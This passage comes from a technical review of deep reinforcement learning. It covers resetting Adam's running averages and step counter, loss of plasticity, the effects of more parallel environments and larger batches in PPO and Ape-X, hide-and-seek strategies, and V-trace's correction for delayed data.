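As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues reset $m$, $v$ and Adam's step counter to zero whenever the agent replaced its target network. They tested this mainly in Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, on 12 randomly chosen Atari games with ten seeds each. They also varied $K$ from its usual value of 8,000 down to 1, with the total number of updates fixed.

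Resetting raised the median score across the games at every value of $K$ except 1. At $K = 1$, Adam retains nothing from earlier gradients, so each weight moves by $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of its latest gradient. The best results came from intermediate values of $K$. Without resets, $K$ made almost no difference to Rainbow's scores.

Asadi and colleagues also tried resetting Adam's running averages at random moments, on average as often as the target network changed. This helped somewhat, but less than resetting them when the target network changed. So part of the benefit came from the timing of the resets, but clearing the averages also helped without it.

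Resets also helped on the same 12 games when Rainbow used RMSProp or Rectified Adam (the RAdam of the previous section), and they helped plain DQN with Adam and RainbowPro, a version of Rainbow that keeps the weights close to the previous target network. RMSProp still scored lower than Adam overall. On 55 games, Rainbow with resets had higher mean and median scores than standard Rainbow, with both Adam and Rectified Adam. The agents with resets also used a smaller $K$, 1,000 for Adam and 4,000 for Rectified Adam instead of the standard 8,000. The smaller $K$ probably explains little of the gain, since changing $K$ alone had barely affected Rainbow in the smaller test.

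In simulated robot tasks, resetting Adam's running averages every 5,000 steps gave only a small improvement. The agents used Soft Actor-Critic, whose target network moves slightly toward the current weights at every step, so there is no obvious moment to reset.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the gains to removing "contamination", by which they mean that the old averages point the optimizer in directions that no longer make sense. They measured the cosine between $m$ and the current gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.389 just before a target change and −0.002 just after, so the old momentum was unrelated to the new gradient but not opposed to it. The 0.389 is harder to interpret because, if $m$ already included the latest gradient, as the paper's notation implies, completely unrelated gradients of equal size would still give a cosine of about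 0.44. The drop may therefore be weak evidence of how useful the momentum had been before the change.

In a further experiment, resetting only $m$ was not effective, resetting only $v$ brought a clear gain, and resetting both worked best. This suggests that errors in the direction of the updates are a smaller part of the problem than errors in their size. The decay rates of the two averages are consistent with this. The old gradients' share of $m$ falls below 1% after 44 updates, but their share of $v$ takes about 4,600 updates to fall that far, so a stale $v$ distorts the size of the updates for much longer than a stale $m$ distorts their direction.

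Asadi and colleagues found that resets raised scores, but they did not measure feature rank, dormant neurons or the ability to learn new targets, so their results do not show that resets preserved plasticity.

### Resetting only the step counter

Ellis and colleagues suspected that a full reset throws away useful information. Their alternative, Adam-Rel, keeps $m$ and $v$ and resets only the step counter, which Adam uses to correct for averages that start at zero. After a reset, the corrections multiply each update by

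$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^n}}{1-0.9^n}$$

This is exactly the inverse of the overshoot formula, so after a very large jump the two cancel and the update stays at the learning rate. If the gradient doesn't jump, Adam-Rel makes the updates much smaller than usual:

| Updates since the target changed | Adam after a very large jump | Adam-Rel after the same jump | Adam-Rel without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
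| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Late in training, Adam-Rel is equivalent to ordinary Adam with a learning-rate schedule that restarts each time the target changes, apart from the small effect of $\delta$.

Ellis and colleagues first tested DQN on Atari-10 with ten seeds, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance, Adam 28.8% and Adam with full resets 23.5%. When the target network changed gradually, Adam improved and Adam-Rel got worse, though Adam-Rel still had the higher median. This is consistent with abrupt changes in the target causing part of Adam's difficulty.

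The poor result for full resets conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' findings, so Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 12 games from the earlier study. Their agents with full resets roughly matched the scores that Asadi and colleagues had published for a similar amount of training, but their ordinary Adam agents did much better than those in the earlier study, so the disagreement is mainly about the baseline. The two teams used different Atari settings, and Ellis and colleagues trained for a third as long. Some of the gain that Asadi and colleagues reported may have come from comparing full resets with an Adam baseline that other settings could have improved.

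With PPO, full resets did much worse than ordinary Adam. PPO makes only 16 updates on each batch in these experiments, so Adam has little time to rebuild its averages. The first update after a full reset also moves almost every weight by the whole learning rate, in a direction set by the gradient from a single minibatch.

Adam-Rel beat Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games with PPO. That count alone is weak evidence, since Adam-Rel would win at least 33 games about 9% of the time if each optimizer were equally likely to win each game. The size of the gains in games where agents already did well is stronger evidence. At the 75th percentile of scores, Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance and Adam reached 220%, while the lower half of the scores looked similar.

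The team also trained PPO agents for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which agents gather resources and unlock achievements. Agents trained with the two optimizers unlocked a similar number of achievements, but those trained with Adam-Rel did better on the hardest ones, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. Ellis and colleagues take this as a sign of better plasticity, because agents learn these skills late in training, but they did not test plasticity directly. The difference also doesn't suggest that the agents had different goals, since the game rewards both achievements and the Adam-Rel agents may have been more capable.

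The PPO comparisons also changed more than the step counter. On Atari, the learning rate was 0.00025 for Adam and 0.002 for Adam-Rel. By the twelfth update on a batch, Adam-Rel's schedule had reduced its learning rate to about 0.0003, so the actual steps differed less than the settings did. The limit on gradient size was ten times as high for Adam-Rel, and the advantage estimator also had a different setting. Ellis and colleagues had tuned these values, so the results compare two tuned configurations.

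Ellis and colleagues measured gradients in Craftax and found much smaller jumps than those in the theory. After each new batch, the overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% with Adam and 45% with Adam-Rel, peaked early and then fell below its starting level. The overshoot formula assumes that the gradient stays high, but even if it did, a 29% jump could never make an update more than 1.29 times the learning rate. These figures are averages over many batches and the whole network, so rare batches or individual weights may have much larger jumps. But for the typical batch, Adam-Rel seems to help mostly by shrinking the updates after the first one, and only a little by preventing an overshoot. Ellis and colleagues also consider this likely, and compare it to lowering the learning rate over time. Researchers could test whether the step counter matters in its own right by comparing Adam-Rel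 with other schedules that restart at the same moments and have the same average learning rate.

### From large updates to networks that stop learning

Most of the networks in these studies use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. A very large weight change can make a unit's input negative for every example. The unit's output and gradient are then both zero, so further training may never reactivate it.

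Lyle and colleagues produced this failure in a small supervised experiment. They trained a network with Adam to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. With Adam's default constants, training soon became unstable, and most of the ReLU units stopped responding. The network could no longer learn labels that a fresh network learned perfectly. A larger $\delta$ and a $v$ that updated faster prevented the failure. The images were the same throughout, so the damage cannot have come from an agent collecting worse data. But they changed the two constants together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

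Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar failure in reinforcement learning (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). They used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, for 50 million steps, whereas most experiments stop at about 3 million. With Adam's usual constants, the average return rose for the first 3 million steps and then collapsed, a breakdown researchers call policy collapse. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its feature rank had dropped sharply. PPO also deteriorated on Hopper and Walker in runs of up to 100 million steps.

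Setting both of Adam's constants to 0.99 made the largest weight changes substantially smaller. It also gave much better returns, averaged over 100 runs, in a harder version of the Ant task where ground friction changed every 2 million steps. This is good evidence that Adam's constants contribute to the collapse. But equal constants did not eliminate the loss of plasticity. The robots still did worse and worse after the first two changes in friction, and their weights kept growing in the version with constant friction. PPO largely kept its performance on Ant only with other changes, such as penalizing large weights while continually replacing little-used units with new ones.

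An agent whose policy has collapsed also sees different situations from one that can walk, so some of the dormant neurons may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Dohare and colleagues' supervised experiments avoid this problem. On a series of digit-recognition tasks with scrambled pixels, about 60% of the units trained with standard Adam died, and the feature rank fell sharply early in training. Networks trained with plain SGD also lost plasticity, but less severely.

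Equal constants do not always help. Ellis and colleagues tried them in PPO and found no improvement on Atari, with three seeds, or in Craftax. Equal constants probably help mainly where standard Adam would otherwise collapse, and it didn't collapse in those runs. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a small, informal test on a simulated racing car, with little tuning, in which PPO with both constants at 0.99 learned very quickly and then also collapsed. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports a grid search on image classifiers that had first trained on a subset of the data. Changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ made little difference to how well they generalised, and a larger $\delta$ removed only part of the problem.

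Networks can also lose plasticity without any dead units. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks built from image datasets, with different optimizers and seeds. Every 5,000 steps they copied the network and measured how well the copy could learn new random targets in 2,000 updates. Agents with more inactive units, lower feature rank or larger weights did not consistently learn worse, and each correlation changed sign between some tasks. In the learning curves from one task, older networks made slower and less steady progress on the new targets but did not get stuck at a higher error. A remedy that only stops Adam's largest updates would not address this slower kind of decline. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) likewise links collapse in PPO to a gradual deterioration of the network's representation.

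### Tests and alternatives from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to an independent test of full resets is still the one by Ellis and colleagues, and its results were unfavorable to full resets. No other team seems to have run a comparable test of Adam-Rel. *Plasticine*, a software package by Yuan and colleagues, offers two optimizers as remedies for plasticity loss, the Kronecker-factored Kron and TRAC, which can pull the weights back towards a reference point. It offers neither Adam-Rel nor a reset of Adam's averages as a remedy.

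Newer studies have mostly proposed different optimizers. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tested one, AdamO, with PPO on simplified versions of four Atari games. The agent cycled through the games 20 times, with 15 million steps per game and the input channels in a new order each time. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn, while PPO with AdamO kept it. This supports the view that the optimizer affects plasticity, but it is not evidence for or against resets.

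*AdamO* (2026) presents a different optimizer with the same name for offline reinforcement learning, where value estimates can grow without limit as the network learns from its own errors. The paper derives a condition under which Adam's updates remain stable and argues that the optimizer alone can trigger or prevent this growth. Since offline agents learn from fixed data, differences in experience cannot explain the effect.

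The idea behind Adam-Rel has also appeared outside reinforcement learning. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes language models in which training removes some weights and later adds others. Each new weight starts with both averages at zero and gets its own step counter, which keeps its first update no larger than the learning rate. If it used the counter for the whole training run, that update would be 3.2 times the learning rate, as in the example above.

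*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traces some of PPO's plateaus to batches of experience that eventually give too poor an estimate of the true objective. Better handling of Adam's running averages will therefore not fix every agent that stops improving.

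## More parallel environments: effects on networks and strategies

Running more copies of an environment in parallel gives the learner more varied experience at each update. It often also changes the batch size, the number of updates or the length of each recorded trajectory, so a higher score can have several causes. Only one of the studies below, on a hide-and-seek game, looked at strategies, and none tested which goal an agent pursues.

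### The same amount of data from more environments

Mayor and colleagues trained PPO on Atari-10 for 100 million steps, with five seeds per setting. Some agents used the standard 8 environments and recorded 128 steps from each before updating, while others used 128 environments and recorded 8 steps from each. Both settings give a batch of 1,024 transitions and, with PPO's default settings, about 1.56 million updates in total. The agents with 128 environments scored higher, and neither the number nor the size of the updates explains the difference.

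The team attributes this to more varied data. At the usual four frames per action, 128 steps last about 8.5 seconds of play, and many of the screens in that time look alike. The other arrangement takes half a second from each of 128 games, which are usually at different points.

Mayor and colleagues measured variety using UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional data on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar points close together where possible. They divided the map into a grid and defined coverage as the share of cells that contained at least one point. Coverage was consistently greater with 128 environments. This fits the explanation, but better play may also account for some of the increase. They also describe the map as showing how the network's internal representations are distributed. If so, two agents could visit the same states and still get different coverage.

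Shorter rollouts also change the advantage estimates. PPO usually computes them from the errors of the value network, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and gives later errors less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps left in the rollout and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The forum post *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* lists standard Atari values of 0.99 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda$. With these values, each error has about 94% of the weight of the one before it, so the sum over $n$ steps has a fraction $1 - 0.9405^n$ of the total weight in an endless rollout. Averaged over all positions in a rollout, that fraction is 88% for 128-step rollouts and 23% for 8-step rollouts.

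The 8-step agents therefore learn from estimates that depend more on the value network and less on the rewards that followed. These estimates are less noisy, but more biased when the value network is wrong. This could help or hurt, and comparing scores doesn't separate it from the effect of variety. Mayor and colleagues checked that the gains from longer rollouts held at several discount factors, but this doesn't show what cutting the rollout to 8 steps does. A direct test would keep 8 environments and 128 steps, but end the sum above after every 8 steps. If those agents matched the ones with 128 environments, the advantage estimates would explain the gain.

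Mayor and colleagues also found an advantage for more environments in two games with randomly generated levels and in simulated robot tasks. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) compared the two ways of enlarging a batch for agents that must keep a cost below a limit. At equal batch size, adding environments gave higher rewards than lengthening rollouts in most cases. Here too, the agents with more environments had shorter rollouts.

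### What larger batches do to the network

Mayor and colleagues also increased the batch size by adding environments or lengthening rollouts. Both changes raised scores, but adding environments helped more. Their network measurements appear to come from these experiments rather than from the pair with equal batch sizes.

With more environments, feature rank rose and the share of dormant neurons fell. The weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and gradient kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme gradients occur) also fell. Mayor and colleagues read these changes as signs of richer features, better plasticity and more stable training.

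More varied data could cause all four changes, but so could a change in the updates. The team used PPO from CleanRL, a collection of reference implementations. PettingZoo's *CleanRL* example shows how this style of code splits a batch: the number of minibatches is fixed, so each one grows with the batch. If Mayor and colleagues kept that rule and the standard 4 minibatches, a larger batch meant fewer and larger updates over the same 100 million steps:

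| Environments × steps | Passes over each batch | Minibatch size | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 128 | 4 | 256 | 1.56 million |
| 128 × 8 | 4 | 256 | 1.56 million |
| 16 × 128 | 4 | 512 | 0.78 million |
| 8 × 128 | 8 | 256 | 3.13 million |
| 16 × 128 | 8 | 512 | 1.56 million |

Halving the number of updates could lower the weight norm by itself. Weights often grow during training, as they did on Ant, and Adam's steps stay about the same size whatever the minibatch size, so weights have less opportunity to grow over half as many updates.

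Mayor and colleagues tested whether the learning rate explained the gains. They doubled the number of environments and tried learning rates above and below the default. The default generally worked best, though the differences were not significant, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the scores. The test doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of fewer updates, because the number of updates was the same at every learning rate.

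Feature rank depends on the input states as well as the network's weights. If researchers measure each network on its own batch, a more varied batch can raise the rank even when the weights are identical. Measuring every network on the same fixed set of states would avoid this.

Gradient kurtosis may overlap with the count of dormant neurons. Mayor and colleagues compute it from logarithms:

$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(L-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}, \qquad L = \log(|g| + c)$$

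where $g$ is the gradient of one weight, $c$ a tiny constant, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of $L$. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. On a logarithmic scale, a gradient of zero is as extreme as a huge one. Suppose the logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a gradient of 0.001, and $c$ is $10^{-8}$. If 1% of the gradients are then exactly zero, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 32. Inactive units can have zero gradients, so a drop in kurtosis may partly mean that fewer units are inactive.

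#### Training repeatedly on the same batch

The number of environments also affects how many passes PPO can make over a batch without losing performance. When Mayor and colleagues raised the number of passes from 4 to 8 and 16, performance fell. With 8 passes, doubling the number of environments eliminated the decline.

More varied data may make repeated training less harmful because the network is less likely to overfit to a few trajectories. But doubling the environments also brings the total number of updates back to 1.56 million (see the table), while each transition still gets 8 passes. So the result could mean that the number of updates matters more than the number of passes.

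PPO on Atari usually uses one set of hidden layers for both the policy and the value estimate. When Mayor and colleagues gave each its own layers, performance collapsed under the default settings, but doubling the number of environments prevented the collapse. A poor result for an architecture may therefore depend on how much data the agents collected for each batch.

#### How far the policy moves

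Two further measures concern the policy itself. Effective sample size shows how evenly the importance weights $r_i$ are spread across the $N$ samples in a batch. As a share of $N$, it equals

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i r_i^2}$$

If the policy hasn't changed, every $r_i$ is 1 and the share is 100%. If half the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.8, the share is 96%, and if they are 1.8 and 0.2, it is 61%. Agents with more environments had a higher effective sample size, which suggests that their policies stayed closer to the ones that collected the data.

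Their policy variance was lower. This is the variance of each action's probability across states, averaged over actions, so a lower value means the agent's action probabilities depend less on the state. Lower variance may go with steadier learning, as Mayor and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't identify the agent's strategy. An agent that always presses the same button has a policy variance of zero, and so does one that presses buttons at random with the same probabilities in every state.

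### Better data or smaller policy changes?

Beukman and colleagues treat each round of PPO, from collecting a batch to finishing all updates on it, as one large step of the policy. If the steps are too large for the amount of noise in the data, the policy bounces around a good solution without settling on it. In this explanation, which doesn't depend on damage to the network, more environments help because each batch gives a better estimate of which changes would raise the return, and because the policy moves less for each transition collected.

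They tested this on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, using a version of PPO that holds the policy close to a running average of its recent weights. With a weak hold, the agents got stuck at a low success rate. When the hold was strengthened, the stuck agents immediately started learning again and eventually did as well as agents trained with a strong hold throughout. Weakening the hold in successful agents made their performance fall to the level where the others had been stuck.

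The stuck networks could evidently still learn, so permanent plasticity loss doesn't explain this plateau. Tuning the learning rate didn't remove the plateau. The experiment shows that PPO can stop improving, and that more environments can help, even when the network is still able to learn. Mayor and colleagues' Atari agents trained on different tasks, so they may still have lost plasticity.

Beukman and colleagues also varied how PPO divides a larger batch. The most reliable method was to keep the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and make more updates. Larger minibatches sometimes made training unstable or lowered the final score. On robot tasks from earlier work, with 24,576 environments, reducing the minibatch from 98,304 transitions to 16,384 greatly improved PPO. Some apparent limits on parallel training therefore come from how the learner uses the data.

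Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics tasks. Agents stopped improving after fewer than 10 billion steps with the standard 2,048 environments, but kept improving up to a trillion steps with about a million. Nearly every environment in Kinetix contains a different task, so more environments also meant more varied tasks in each batch. But smaller policy changes appear to account for part of the gain. With the number of environments fixed at 8,192, dividing the learning rate by five avoided the early plateau, and holding the policy closer to its recent average delayed it.

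A learner doesn't strictly need parallel machines to get these effects. Beukman and colleagues note that an agent could run fewer environments for longer, save the experience and train only when the batch is large enough. This would take more time but could have the same effect as running more environments. They also cite earlier work in which parallel environments added little variety because they were all at similar points in the task. The proposed remedy was to start them at different times. Staggered starts matter most with short rollouts. If 128 games start together and each contributes 8 steps, the first batch contains only opening moves.

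#### When more environments hurt

More environments don't always improve learning from a fixed amount of experience. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), which introduces an alternative to PPO, found that its agents generally did better with fewer environments and more rounds of training when the total number of steps was fixed. When the number of rounds was fixed at 200, both this method and PPO generally did better with more environments, but the added environments also gave the agents more data.

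By contrast, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) generally reports better results with more parallel environments in a maze task. The total number of steps was held constant, and results improved even though the agents made fewer updates on larger minibatches.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Beukman and colleagues found that the best policy step gets smaller as the training budget grows. Agents with few environments change their policies quickly, which helps in a short run but may stop them improving in a long one, while agents with many environments start more slowly and can improve for longer. A comparison at a single training budget could therefore favour either few or many environments.

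### More actors in Ape-X

Seven years before Mayor and colleagues' study, Horgan and colleagues tested Ape-X, which learns action values from a shared replay memory, with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors. They trained the agents for 35 hours on six Atari games, keeping the network, the update rule and the number of updates per second the same. Scores consistently improved as the number of actors rose.

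Runs with more actors also generated much more experience, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of actors, even though the learner did the same amount of work in every run. The 256 actors generated about 9,000 transitions per second, or 1.1 billion in 35 hours. At the same speed per actor, 8 actors would generate about 35 million. Mayor and colleagues kept total experience fixed, which may be one reason their PQN agents barely gained from more environments while the Ape-X agents gained a lot.

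The number of actors also determined how often the learner reused each transition. The learner processed 9,700 samples per second, so it could train on each new transition about once on average with 256 actors and about 35 times with 8. Horgan and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of more actors to better exploration and less overfitting. The overfitting explanation fits the PPO results, where too many passes over the same batch hurt performance and more environments reduced the damage.

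More actors also made the data more recent. The memory held a million transitions in each run. At the rates above, 256 actors would replace its contents in less than two minutes, or about 2,100 updates, while 8 actors would need about an hour, or nearly 68,000 updates. To test whether recency explained the gain, Horgan and colleagues ran 32 actors and stored every transition eight times. This replaced the memory's contents as fast as 256 actors would, but the scores didn't reach the level of 256 actors, and duplicating the data sometimes lowered them.

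Recency alone therefore can't explain the improvement, but it may still contribute. The copies also left only 125,000 different transitions in the memory, and this loss of variety could have offset a benefit from newer data.

The remaining rival explanation was that the actors followed different policies. Actor $i$ out of $N$, counting from zero, takes a random action with probability

$$\epsilon_i = 0.4^{\,1 + 7i/(N-1)}$$

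With 8 actors, the exponents are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so the probabilities are 40%, 16%, 6.4% and so on down to 0.07%. With 256 actors, the range is the same, but the values are closer together.

Horgan and colleagues replaced the full set of probabilities with six values. To compare the two fairly, they measured scores with a separate actor that contributed no data and acted randomly 0.16% of the time. The full set was slightly better overall, but six values were enough for good results. Six levels of exploration still provide plenty of diversity, so the test shows only that the agent doesn't need hundreds. Measuring how much diversity matters would require a run in which all actors used the same probability.

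These experiments measured scores, so they don't show whether agents trained with 8 and 256 actors had different features or strategies. Comparisons between Ape-X and other methods, such as those in the Atari Model Zoo, can't isolate the effect of the number of actors either, because the learning algorithms also differ.

### Batch size and strategy in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) show the clearest link between the training setup and visible strategies in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated playing area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received a reward of 1 at each time step when all of them were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody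 received this reward, so the hiders had time to prepare.

The reward didn't mention boxes or ramps, but agents learned to use them in six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. Hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls of the shelters.
4. Hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the playing area and locked them before building a shelter.
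5. Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the shelter, which the simulated physics allowed.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes as well.

Baker and colleagues trained their agents with PPO and Adam on Rapid, the distributed system behind OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, where stale data was also a concern. In the default setup, each minibatch contained 64,000 chunks of 10 consecutive time steps, and agents reached the fourth stage, ramp defence, after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. When the team varied the batch size, agents trained with larger batches reached ramp defence in far fewer hours because they needed fewer updates. The number of games required changed only slightly among batches of 32,000 chunks or more. Runs with 16,000 and 8,000 chunks never converged.

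The experiment varied the batch size, meaning the amount of data used to compute each gradient, so it is only indirectly about the number of parallel environments. Its main result is that halving the default batch made little difference to the number of games agents needed to reach the same stage, but halving it again prevented them from reaching that stage at all.

Baker and colleagues measured the time to reach ramp defence, which does not show whether batch size determined the strategy the agents learned. If a run never reaches ramp defence, the agents may still be learning slowly, their training may have become unstable, or they may have settled on another successful strategy. The reported result is closest to failed learning. To establish that the small-batch agents learned a different strategy, researchers would have to show that these agents had a stable way of playing that worked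 about as well against the same opponents.

The learning rate could also be responsible. Baker and colleagues list a rate of 0.0003 for the default batch. A common rule for Adam, which Beukman and colleagues use, scales the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which gives about 0.0001 for 8,000 chunks. If the small-batch runs kept the original rate, their updates may have been too large for such noisy gradients.

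Competition makes these results harder to interpret, because each team is part of the other's environment. Hiders have little reason to lock ramps until seekers use them. If a small batch kept the seekers from learning to use ramps, the hiders might never learn to lock them, even if they were able to. Researchers could test this by training hiders with the same small batch against fixed seekers that already use ramps. If the hiders then learned to lock the ramps, it would suggest that they hadn't done so before because of the opponents they faced, rather than because they couldn't learn to.

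Another experiment in the same paper did produce visibly different strategies, but the differences came from changes to the environment. Baker and colleagues kept the batch size constant and reduced the random variation between games. With one agent on each team and no walls, training stopped after two stages, and hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. With larger teams and no walls, four stages appeared.

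PPO's value network normally had access to the entire playing area, including objects the agents couldn't see. Baker and colleagues also tried hiding those objects from the value network, and with the same amount of computation, agents never got beyond using ramps. The policies had the same information when acting in both cases, so the difference came from training. As with the small batches, however, the change may have slowed learning rather than led the agents to a different strategy.

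Learning to lock ramps also doesn't give hiders a new goal, because locking ramps and building shelters are both ways to stay out of sight, which is what hiders are rewarded for. A variant with food comes closer to testing goals. Hiders there could earn extra reward by eating while hidden, and the food kept reappearing at new places in the middle of the playing area. When it appeared within a small region, hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole region, but when the region was larger, they built a small shelter and ignored the food. The size of the region caused this change, but the same game could show whether agents that hide equally well but were trained with different batch sizes differ in whether they go after the food.

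## Delay between actors and learner in distributed game agents

When actors and learner don't wait for each other, the learner trains on games that an older version of its policy played. Three projects from 2018 and 2019 shaped how game agents handle this delay. IMPALA reweighted the old data, OpenAI's Dota 2 system kept the delay as short as possible, and R2D2 dealt with memory states that old weights had produced. The projects measured scores, learning speed and value estimates, but none tested which goal an agent pursues.

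### Why old data mislead the learner

Suppose that in some situation an actor's policy fires at a wall half the time, while the learner's newer policy does so only 1% of the time. Half of the data from that situation still shows wasted shots. A learner that doesn't correct for the delay keeps training on a mistake it now rarely makes, and gets too little data on its current behavior.

*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) isolates this problem in a small sequence task rather than a game. Each actor used a policy drawn at random from the learner's last $D+1$ checkpoints, and every run lasted 1,000 updates. At $D = 30$, an average delay of 15 updates, the standard methods stalled at errors about ten times those of the paper's own method. The test measured the delayed actor's error, so part of that error comes from evaluating an older policy.

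*Sample Factory* (2020), which describes a fast training system for 3D games, lists the two causes of delay described earlier: old weights in the actors, and batches too large for a single update. The way machines pass weights to one another can also affect the delay. In *Lamarckian Platform* (2022), a system for commercial games, the delay rose sharply as CPUs were added when new weights were sent through a flat network layout. Agents then performed worse after the same number of samples. Passing the weights along a tree of machines reduced the problem.

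### How V-trace corrects for delay

V-trace is IMPALA's correction. It changes both the target that the value network learns to match and the weight of each action in the policy update. Let $\mu$ be the actor's policy and $\pi$ the learner's. For a trajectory of $n$ steps, the learner does the following:

1. For each recorded action, compute the importance weight $w_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\mu(a_t \mid s_t)$.
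2. Cap the weight at two truncation levels, $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$, with $\bar\rho \ge \bar c$. This gives $\rho_t = \min(\bar\rho, w_t)$ and $c_t = \min(\bar c, w_t)$.
3. Compute the value network's one-step errors, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.
4. Add the weighted errors to the current estimate to get the value target:

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k \left(\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} c_{t+i}\right) \rho_{t+k}\, \delta_{t+k}$$

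5. Move $V(s_t)$ towards $v_t$, and change the policy in the direction $\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.

For $k = 0$ the product equals 1. The weight $\rho$ determines how much each error counts, and the product of the $c$ weights determines how much of a later error carries back to an earlier state. If the policy hasn't changed since the actor fetched it and $\bar c$ is at least 1, every weight is 1. The target is then the ordinary one, which is the rewards along the trajectory plus the estimated value of the last state.

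Take three steps with importance weights 2, 0.5 and 3 and errors 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and set $\gamma$ to 1. With both truncation levels at 1, V-trace raises the value estimate by

$$1 \times 0.2 + (1 \times 0.5) \times 0.4 + (1 \times 0.5 \times 1) \times 1.0 = 0.9$$

Without truncation, the same steps would raise it by 3.8, and 3.0 of that would come from the last step. Long trajectories make this much worse. IMPALA's actors recorded 100 steps at a time in the DeepMind Lab tasks, a set of 3D environments. If every weight were 1.1, their product over 100 steps would multiply the last error by almost 14,000.

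### The policy that V-trace evaluates

Truncation makes the estimates less noisy, but it also changes what they are estimates of. The value network stops changing, on average, when the weighted errors in each state average zero. The actor takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid s)$, and the error then gets the weight $\min(\bar\rho, \pi/\mu)$. Multiplying the two gives $\min(\bar\rho\mu, \pi)$, so the condition is

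$$\sum_a \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \mid s, a\big] = 0$$

After division by the sum of the minimums, this is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy. That policy is

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b \mid s),\, \pi(b \mid s)\big)}$$

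Espeholt and colleagues proved that V-trace converges to the value of $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ when a table holds a separate value for every state. The level $\bar c$ affects only how fast it converges.

In a one-step game with a single state and two actions, the actor might choose the actions with probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the learner with probabilities $(0.1, 0.9)$. With $\bar\rho = 1$, the smaller of the actor's and learner's probabilities is 0.1 for each action, so V-trace evaluates the policy $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the actions earn 0 and 1, the learned value is 0.5, while the learner's policy is worth 0.9.

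The data show where the missing value goes. The actor takes the good action a tenth of the time, and the learner takes it nine times as often. Each such sample should therefore have a weight of 9, but V-trace gives it a weight of 1. Other truncation levels give other values:

| $\bar\rho$ | Policy that V-trace evaluates | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1), the actor's policy | 0.10 |
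| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 9 or more | (0.1, 0.9), the learner's policy | 0.90 |

A high truncation level would remove the bias but bring back the noise. Espeholt and colleagues tried levels of 1, 10 and 100 for $\bar\rho$, and 1 worked best. The policy change in the example is also extreme for a delay of a few updates. If the learner's policy has only moved from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$, the learned value is 0.56 and the correct one is 0.60.

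A biased value can still change what an agent does. Suppose one door leads to the state in the example and another leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.7. V-trace values the first door at 0.5, so the policy update favours the second, although the learner would earn 0.9 behind the first. In IMPALA this bias should be short-lived, because the actors soon fetch the new weights and it disappears once their policy matches the learner's. A replay memory keeps old data, so the bias can last as long as those data remain in it.

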